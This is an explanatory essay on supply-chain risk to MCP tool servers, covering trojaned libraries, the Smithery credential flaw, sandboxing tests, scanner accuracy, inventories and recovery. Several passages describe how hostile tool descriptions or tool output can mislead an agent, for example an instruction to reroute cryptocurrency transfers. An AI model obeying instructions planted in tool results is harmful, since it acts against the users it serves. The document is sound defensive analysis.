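Attackers used their access to Trivy to reach LiteLLM, and the Shai-Hulud worms automated the same step by publishing with whatever credentials they found. Zorz mentions a variant that hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI in June 2026 and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

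Only some stolen credentials let a thief infect another component. A stolen calendar key gives access to a calendar, which may harm its owner, but it does not let the thief publish a library. That requires the credentials of someone who maintains software or runs a build. If a trojan reaches a thousand laptops, nearly all the keys it steals may be useless for spreading it further, but one key belonging to the maintainer of a popular library could be enough.

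Long-lived keys make it easier for one compromise to reach many agents. The security company GitGuardian says most MCP servers log in to outside services with ordinary API keys, although the protocol's documentation recommends OAuth, a login system that can issue narrower and shorter-lived access. A thief has more time to use a stolen API key, which often permits more than the server needs. GitGuardian also notes that OAuth has limits. In the 2025 attack on the sales software company Salesloft, attackers used stored OAuth credentials to access its customers' data, affecting hundreds of companies.

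### How many installations would a trojan reach?

The following example puts numbers on sharing and arrival. Each number is an assumption, and some have better support than others.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Local installations with the library in their tree | 100,000 | Invented, to give a round number |
| Share that would accept the bad release | 88% | FutureSearch's share of packages that allowed a trojaned LiteLLM |
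| Time between rebuilds | Two days, at random moments | One server on Corelight's workstation |
| Time the bad release is available | 46 minutes | FutureSearch's estimate for LiteLLM |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Of 100,000 installations, 88% accept the release, which leaves 88,000.
2. Two days are 2,880 minutes. The chance that a rebuild falls within a particular 46 minutes is 46 ÷ 2,880, or about 1.6%.
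3. 1.6% of 88,000 is about 1,400.

About 1,400 installations would get the trojan. Of the other 98,600, version rules would protect 12,000, and the remaining 86,600 would avoid it only by lucky timing.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Installations reached |
|---|---|
| None | About 1,400 |
| The release is available for 2 hours 32 minutes, PyPI's figure for LiteLLM | About 4,600 |
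| 45% accept the release, the middle of PyPI's estimate of installations that fetched the newest LiteLLM | About 700 |
| Both of these changes | About 2,400 |
| Only the rebuild time changes, to once every 30 days | About 90 |

PyPI's figures suit this calculation better than FutureSearch's because the longer window fits the evidence from McMahon's laptop and the 45% is a share of installations, not packages. With both of PyPI's figures, the estimate is 2,400.

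The rebuild time has the weakest support because it comes from one server on one workstation. A user whose launcher keeps reusing a stored copy might go months without a rebuild.

Rebuilds are not randomly timed either, because people start their computers in the morning. Suppose everyone works the same eight hours and each installation rebuilds once every two working days. If the 46 minutes fall during working hours, the chance of a rebuild triples and the trojan reaches about 4,200 installations, compared with none if they fall at night. With users spread around the world, the result would be in between.

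Two real attacks suggest that the example is roughly realistic. The trojaned `debug` and `chalk` releases were available for about two hours. Although 99% of cloud environments contained at least one of the targeted packages, Wiz found the malicious code in only about 10%. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that about 80% of environments used axios, and that Wiz saw the malware from the trojaned March 2026 releases run in 3% of affected environments.

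These shares are higher than the example's 1.4%, as one would expect, because a cloud environment can contain many programs and only one of them has to fetch the bad release. The difference between 10% and 3% is harder to interpret because Wiz counted files in one case and running malware in the other. The time of day may also have mattered, since the `debug` attack began during the morning on the American east coast, while the first bad axios release appeared at 00:21 UTC, when most of Europe was asleep.

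In both cases, counting everyone who used the library would have overestimated how many got the trojan by at least a factor of ten. The number of victims can be smaller still. Wiz says the thieves behind the `debug` attack reportedly stole very little cryptocurrency, and that the main harm was the countless hours companies spent checking whether they were safe.

### The same agents behind one hosted server

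Now suppose the 100,000 agents all use one remote server. Its operator has the same 88% chance of accepting the bad release and the same 1.6% chance of rebuilding in time to get it, so the chance of both is about 1.4%. If both happen, the trojan is on the server that all 100,000 agents use; otherwise, no agent is affected.

| | 100,000 local installations | One hosted server |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agents affected | About 1,400 | About 1,400 |
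| Usual result of one attack | Between 1,330 and 1,480 | None |
| Chance that no agent is affected | Practically zero | 98.6% |
| Chance that every agent is affected | Practically zero | 1.4% |

An individual user has the same 1.4% risk either way, but the harm is distributed differently. With local installations, every successful attack on the library has some victims. With one hosted server, about 70 of every 71 attacks have no victims, and the other one affects every user.

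Dividing the agents among several operators gives a result in between. If ten servers each serve 10,000 agents and their operators rebuild independently, the chance that at least one server gets the trojan is about 13%. The expected number of affected agents remains 1,400, but a single bad rebuild affects 10,000 agents instead of 100,000.

In practice, operators and users don't face equal odds of compromise. This is the best argument for FutureSearch's move to remote hosting, which gave the company control over the one version in use. If careful work cuts the operator's risk to a tenth of the users', the expected number of affected agents falls from 1,400 to 140.

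McMahon concedes that remote hosting isn't always practical. A server that edits local files has to run where the files are, unless someone uploads them.

Some operators secure their servers poorly. For *Exposed by Design*, Nicolás Padilla tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of those servers, 91.8% had no OAuth login. The share that anyone could misuse may be lower, because some servers may have used another kind of login and those that offer only public information may not need one. But 687 tools on the servers Padilla confirmed let a caller run system commands without access controls.

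Padilla also found that 41.6% of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, and takes this as a sign that developers put servers online as quickly as they would a weekend project. Some of the missing servers may only have been demonstrations or have moved to another address. Even so, a user who switches from a well-managed laptop to one of these servers could easily be worse off.

A large hosted server also attracts attackers. The example assumes that the attacker trojans a library and waits to see who installs it. An attacker who knows that 100,000 agents depend on one server can instead attack that server directly, so its odds of being compromised are no longer the same as a single laptop's.

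### Smithery

In June 2025, GitGuardian found a flaw that put more than 3,000 hosted servers at risk at once. The servers were on Smithery, a registry that also runs other people's MCP servers on its own infrastructure. A developer submits a server's source code and build instructions, and Smithery builds the server and puts it online.

Those instructions included a setting for the folder that contained the server's code. Smithery did not check that this folder belonged to the submitted project, so a developer could include files from elsewhere on the build machine. One of those files held a credential for Fly.io, the cloud platform where Smithery ran the servers.

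Smithery needed the credential to store finished servers, but the credential also gave control over the machines that ran them. GitGuardian used it to list 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and to run commands on one of them. The researchers then recorded the traffic reaching a server and found a customer's key for the search service Brave. According to GitGuardian, an attacker could have done the same on the other servers and collected the keys of thousands of customers.

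That is a plausible estimate of what was possible, but it isn't a count of customers. Many of the servers may have had few users. Guo and colleagues, who examined Smithery's listings a month or more later, considered only 2,588 of 6,751 valid after removing placeholders, abandoned projects and similar entries.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

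The case shows how servers that appear separate can fail together. The 3,000 servers had different authors and presumably different libraries, so a trojan in one library would have reached only some of them, but the credential reached them all. In the earlier example with ten operators, dividing the agents would not help if all ten used the same hosting company and it made a mistake like this one. Because no trojaned library was involved, the case doesn't show how likely a bad release is to reach a hosted server.

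A trojaned library could create the same situation if it ran on the hosting company's build machine and found such a credential there. GitGuardian expects more attacks on places that hold many companies' secrets, and recommends considering this when choosing where to run a server.

### Is any of this specific to AI?

In FutureSearch's account, McMahon finds it ironic that after almost a year of public warnings about tricked language models, the company fell victim to "regular old supply chain attacks, no tricking of LLMs required". The account's advice is also familiar: pin dependencies, use lock files and check packages before upgrading.

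Much of the research supports this view. *Exposed by Design* compares MCP to the early years of npm, when the number of packages also grew quickly, many had a single author and few people reviewed them. It cites Zimmermann and colleagues, who showed that one vulnerable npm package can expose hundreds of thousands of dependent projects. Kraishan calls the weaknesses of MCP servers "mundane", though the census found a less ordinary problem in the registry, which does not keep versions of the tool definitions that agents rely on.

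Shen and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that compromising traditional software affects only that application, whereas a compromised MCP server "affects every agent that connects to it". Such a server could steal data from all of them, falsify their results or use them to attack other systems.

This claim is wrong as a contrast with older software, because a compromised web server has always been able to harm everyone who visits it. The polyfill.io attack of 2024, for example, reached more than 100,000 websites through one shared service. The claim also has little bearing on local servers, which typically have a single client. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker publishes a hostile update to a popular server and compromises every organisation that uses it simultaneously. With local installations, the update would reach only those that installed it before someone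 withdrew it, as in the example of the 1,400.

Majeed and colleagues make a better case that tool servers differ from ordinary libraries. A programmer writes the calls to an ordinary library into the program, where a reviewer can read them in advance. With a tool server, the model selects which tools to call and what to send them during the conversation. Nobody can list those calls beforehand, so a reviewer can't tell from the host's code what a compromised server will be able to trigger.

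Their claim that there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers is too strong. OSV has records for both the trojaned Postman server and the flawed `mcp-remote`, and ordinary scanners can use those records. The claim is more accurate for remote servers, where users have no package to look up.

The objection holds for how trojans arrive and how they steal keys. A lock file would have protected McMahon's laptop whether or not the program that needed LiteLLM was a tool server. Tool servers differ because a compromised one can also do harm through the results it returns. Isolation works well against an ordinary hostile library, because a program with no keys and no network connection has little to steal and no way to send it. But a sandboxed tool server still has to return text to the agent, and the agent may have access to the user's email.

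Ordinary programs can also pass harmful text to one another, but the receiving program usually has a fixed set of responses. A model can respond to a sentence in a diary entry by calling any tool it has.

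## Limiting the damage and recovering

Sandboxes and similar limits are meant for cases where a bad release gets past version pins, waiting periods and provenance checks. They let its code run but restrict what it can read, where it can send data and how long a stolen key remains useful. A sandboxed trojan can't steal keys that the sandbox blocks it from reading, but it can still mislead an agent.

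| Measure | Step it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One process per server | Direct access to another server's working memory, in most cases | Every file and key that the same user account can read |
| A separate user account for the server | Reading the user's private files | The network, and any keys the server itself holds |
| A container with only a few folders | Reading files outside those folders | Everything the server needs for its work |
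| A narrow credential | Using the account for other purposes | Misuse of the permitted actions |
| A short-lived credential | Using a stolen copy days later | Use before it expires |
| A limit on outgoing connections | Sending data straight to the attacker | Sending data through a permitted service |

Local tool servers already run as separate processes, but usually under one account, so process separation alone adds little protection. It also doesn't isolate the libraries within a server from each other.

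### What a container stopped in tests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs each MCP server in its own container. Each server starts with no access. Its manifest lists the kinds of access the server may request, and the user approves specific folders and web addresses.

The researchers wrote a server that steals a private SSH key and ran it three ways. Without a container, it sent the key out. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key at all.

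They also tested servers from two public collections. The system stopped nine attacks, including one that redirected map requests to an unapproved address. It did not stop an attack from a time server whose tool description included an instruction to send cryptocurrency transfers through a different account, because the model would follow it using another server's permitted tool.

These were hostile servers, but the limits apply to the whole process, so they should also hold for a trojaned library once the server is running. Installation is a weak point because the container downloads the server's package before the network limits take effect. A library that runs code during installation could send out any key already in the container. An operator can avoid this by building the image in advance, without keys, and adding the keys only once the limits are in place.

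A container adds little delay. In the tests, it added 0.09 to 0.43 seconds to a server's start-up and an average of less than a millisecond to operations such as reading a file.

Deciding what to allow takes more work. Bühler and colleagues used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. Of these manifests, 83.1% included outgoing network access and 74.1% included reading files as needed permissions, so an operator can't simply turn both off. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 verdicts from the servers' developers, 17 of them favourable, because most of the 96 developers asked never replied. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 manifests matched a human's exactly. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would break a feature but not expose anything.

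A careless configuration can also remove the protection a container provides. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a configuration entry that starts a container but gives it access to the computer's entire disk. The three hosts in the study, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, accepted malicious start-up settings in every trial.

### A trojan in an email server

In an invented example, `mail-server` sends messages for an agent through an email provider, and its dependencies include the trojaned `header-reader` 2.4. The host initially starts the server with the user's full permissions. *Otto-Support*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, includes a program that lists what such a server can read: SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and command history. The trojan could copy all of these within seconds.

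The user then moves the server into a container with none of the user's folders. The server can contact only the provider's address, and it holds one credential, which allows sending email but not reading it.

| What the trojan tries | Full permissions | Container |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's keys and files | Works | Fails |
| Read the inbox | Works if the server's key allows it | Fails |
| Contact the attacker's server | Works | Fails |
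| Read the messages the agent sends | Works | Works |
| Add a hidden recipient | Works | Works |
| Write to strangers in the user's name | Works | Works |
| Return false results to the agent | Works | Works |

The container prevents the worst theft but not misuse of the email. `postmark-mcp` needed only to add a hidden recipient, so it would have worked in this container. The limit on connections is also weaker than it looks. Because an email provider delivers to almost anyone, the trojan could email the credential to the attacker, who could then send messages from elsewhere until someone cancelled the credential.

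Keeping the credential outside the container would prevent that. Docker does this for its AI code reviewers, whose requests pass through a separate program that adds the key. With the same setup, `mail-server` could send messages only while it was running and would have no key to leak. A company that emails only its own staff could also have the provider reject outside recipients, though this wouldn't work for a general email server.

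*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends short-lived credentials and tokens limited to the rights of a single tool. Credentials that expire after an hour would hinder a thief who takes days to sort through stolen keys, as the LiteLLM attackers may have done. But a trojan that keeps running can use each new credential as soon as the server receives it.

A misled agent can also carry data past a network limit, as in the diary example. Errico and colleagues point out that an agent connected to several servers can bridge the boundaries between them.

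### Review before listing

Some catalogue operators try to catch hostile code before users install it. Docker checks nightly for newer commits of the servers it has pinned, and its AI reviewers, Claude Code and Codex, examine the changes. The reviewers run in containers with read-only access to the code and no direct internet connection, because hostile code could contain instructions aimed at them.

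A critical finding blocks the update, while less serious ones produce a warning or pass. When Docker described the system in December 2025, people still checked the reports, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically eventually. I would want to see the system's error rates before it does. Docker had found security mistakes but nothing malicious, which could mean that the servers were clean or that the reviewers had missed something.

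The review also covers the server's own repository. If the build chooses library versions each time it runs, `header-reader` 2.4 can enter the image without appearing in the changes the agents read.

Many marketplaces appear to check much less. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that 9 of 11 accepted a malicious test server without review and that only GitHub's registry blocked it, which leaves one marketplace unaccounted for. The test is good evidence that a listing often means little, but weaker evidence that GitHub's checks are thorough, since blocking one hostile server doesn't show that the registry would detect a trojan buried several levels deep in a server's dependencies.

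In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX recommends using only verified sources, such as GitHub's registry. That would exclude the simplest impostors, but Postman's official server was trojaned in 2025.

### Detection and false alarms

The best measurements of how well tools detect malicious packages come from ordinary npm packages. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. The best tool, IntelGuard, had an F1 score of 95.98%. F1 combines the share of malicious packages a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The tools other than the top two caught between 44% and 99% of the malicious packages.

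Nearly half the packages in that test were malicious, but hostile releases are rare among real updates. A tool that caught 96% of the malicious packages in the test, and was right in 96% of its alerts, would also flag about 3.5% of the harmless packages. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 new releases were hostile, the tool would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 350 false alarms. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the harmless packages in the test were popular, and popular packages tend to trigger more of them.

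Attackers could also make detection harder. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages made no attempt to evade detection, which they attribute to npm not requiring scans before publication. If npm introduced compulsory scanning, attackers would have more reason to hide their code.

The evidence for tool servers is more limited. *When MCP Servers Attack* generated 120 hostile servers, of which mcp-scan flagged 4. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code, caught all ten servers with hostile start-up code but only two of ten with misleading tool output. The start-up result is weaker than it seems because the generator had only seven pieces of hostile start-up code to choose from. The study included no harmless servers, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

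The scanner mcp-scan has to start a server to inspect it, so a trojan that runs at start-up can steal keys before the scan finishes. AI-Infra-Guard avoids this, but each of its scans took about ten minutes and cost $0.50.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) measured how often detection tools miss malicious agent skills and how often they flag harmless ones. Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. A scanner from Cisco flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. A simple classifier trained on the words in skills caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, so neither tool would be much use for automatically deciding which skills to allow.

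Scanners for accidental flaws do better. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports no false alarms and a 7.7% miss rate in a test on 260 servers, partly because it confirms each flaw by triggering it. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), reviewers confirmed 124 of 150 reported flaws. These rates don't apply to trojans, whose authors may use ordinary functions for a hostile purpose. Nobody appears to have published both false-alarm and miss rates for trojaned libraries inside tool servers.

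### Knowing what is installed

When someone reports that `header-reader` 2.4 is hostile, a company needs to find out which of its servers contain it. It can check each server's software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of every component in a program. *MCP04:2025*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends making an SBOM for each server, with versions and hashes, and storing it with the installed server.

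The list has to cover the whole dependency tree. Bindfort's *Your MCP dependency scan can pass and still miss HIGH vulnerabilities* reports a check of five official example servers, in which all ten findings came from one old version of the TypeScript SDK. A list of only the servers' names would not have included that SDK.

Finding the servers can be harder than listing their libraries. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain that each client declares its servers in a different file and location. Claude Desktop uses `claude_desktop_config.json`, Claude Code uses `.claude.json`, Codex uses `config.toml` and Cursor uses `mcp.json`. Developers can also declare a server in a file inside a single project. Their detector misses those servers because it reads only the files in the user's profile. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments,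 in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server and some servers were missing from the central inventory.

Even a complete set of these files doesn't provide an SBOM, because a launcher may choose the libraries later. For a server like the one at Corelight, whose libraries kept changing, an SBOM made on Monday could be wrong by Thursday. An SBOM for a container image that includes its libraries stays correct until someone rebuilds the image.

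Some researchers want broader lists. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that an inventory should include a server's tool descriptions and high-risk inputs, since these affect what an agent does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that adds models, prompts and connected servers, but offers no working tool to produce one. An ordinary SBOM is enough to find `header-reader` 2.4. The broader lists would help the company work out afterwards what the compromised server could have led its agents to do.

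### Recovery, in order

Recovering from a trojaned library requires finding every copy of it. After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM told users to check their computers, build systems, container images and logs for the two bad versions. The simplest test it gave uses pip to show which version is installed, but this covers only one Python environment. On Callum McMahon's laptop, the trojan was in uvx's separate store, so that test would have missed it.

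LiteLLM also published two user-written scripts that search GitHub and GitLab build logs. By default, they cover 08:00 to 12:44 UTC on the current day. Anyone running them on a later day has to enter the date of the attack, and should also extend the end time, because PyPI's timeline lists the quarantine at about 13:11. Both scripts skip jobs whose logs they can't retrieve, so an empty result doesn't prove that a company was unaffected.

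The search should include any private mirror, which is a company's own copy of a package registry. Public mirrors can keep malicious files long after the registry removes them. Guo, Liu and colleagues recovered 4,547 removed malicious versions from such mirrors for their test. A private mirror could also keep supplying a trojan.

**Isolating the machine** means disconnecting it from the network, stopping the server and preventing the host from starting it again. McMahon triggered the LiteLLM trojan a second time by reopening Cursor. If investigators will need the malicious files and the logs, someone should save copies before deleting anything.

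Disconnecting the affected machine is a safer first step than replacing credentials, which LiteLLM's instructions put first, because the worm in the Tensorlake package ran more of the attacker's code if the owner cancelled a stolen GitHub token. Disconnecting takes a minute and barely delays replacing the credentials.

**The owner has to use a clean machine to replace every credential the trojan could read**, including those that belong to other programs. The owner also has to cancel the old credentials and check whether anyone has used them since the theft. Aqua Security replaced only some of its credentials after an early break-in at Trivy, and the attackers used the rest to get back in.

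This step is much easier if the server was already isolated. If `mail-server` ran in the container described above, its owner has one credential to replace. If it ran with full permissions, the owner may have to replace everything Bishop Fox's program lists. In both cases, someone should check the provider's records for unfamiliar recipients, because replacing a key does not recover emails that were already sent.

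To recover, the user deletes the affected environment and stored packages, then reinstalls from a lock file with hashes or a container image made before the attack. LiteLLM advised users to look for the malicious `.pth` file, but a machine without it may still be compromised, because version 1.82.7 never included one. If a trojan ran with full permissions, the cautious choice is to reinstall the whole system, because the trojan may have left files in other projects.

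### Who is expected to act

OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, lists dependency tampering as its fourth risk. OWASP recommends inventories, pinned versions, signatures, scanning, and sandboxes that limit file and network access. It also tells organisations to use internal mirrors and block direct downloads from the public internet. A configuration entry that uses `npx` would then work only if it fetched packages from the mirror.

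OWASP has separate guides for server developers and for organisations that use other people's servers. *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026) recommends that developers isolate sessions and secure their deployments. The *CheatSheet* (2025) recommends that organisations sandbox the servers they use and grant them only the access they need. Docker's *MCP Security* suggests enforcing such rules at a gateway between hosts and servers, which would permit only approved tools and keep a log. A gateway can block a suspicious tool call, but it won't detect a trojan reading files on a laptop.

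*When MCP Servers Attack* recommends that registries review servers before and after release, that hosts reject dangerous configurations, and that users inspect the source code and run servers under a restricted account. Asking users to run servers under a restricted account is reasonable, but asking them to inspect the source code is not. The old server on McMahon's laptop brought in 77 packages, and hardly anyone will read that much code before using a server.

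Server authors know best what access their software needs, but about three-quarters of the developers whom Bühler and colleagues contacted did not answer a request to check a ready-made list of permissions. Registries can withdraw a bad release but can't remove it from the machines that already have it.

Host makers are in the best position to protect ordinary users, because the host starts every local server. It could run each one in a container by default, with no access to personal folders and only the keys that the server needs. Some servers would stop working until the user granted more access, and some users would grant everything to end the interruptions. Companies face a similar problem with lists of approved servers. Bishop Fox advises them to let employees request new servers, because people who can't get one approved may run it somewhere the security team won't notice.
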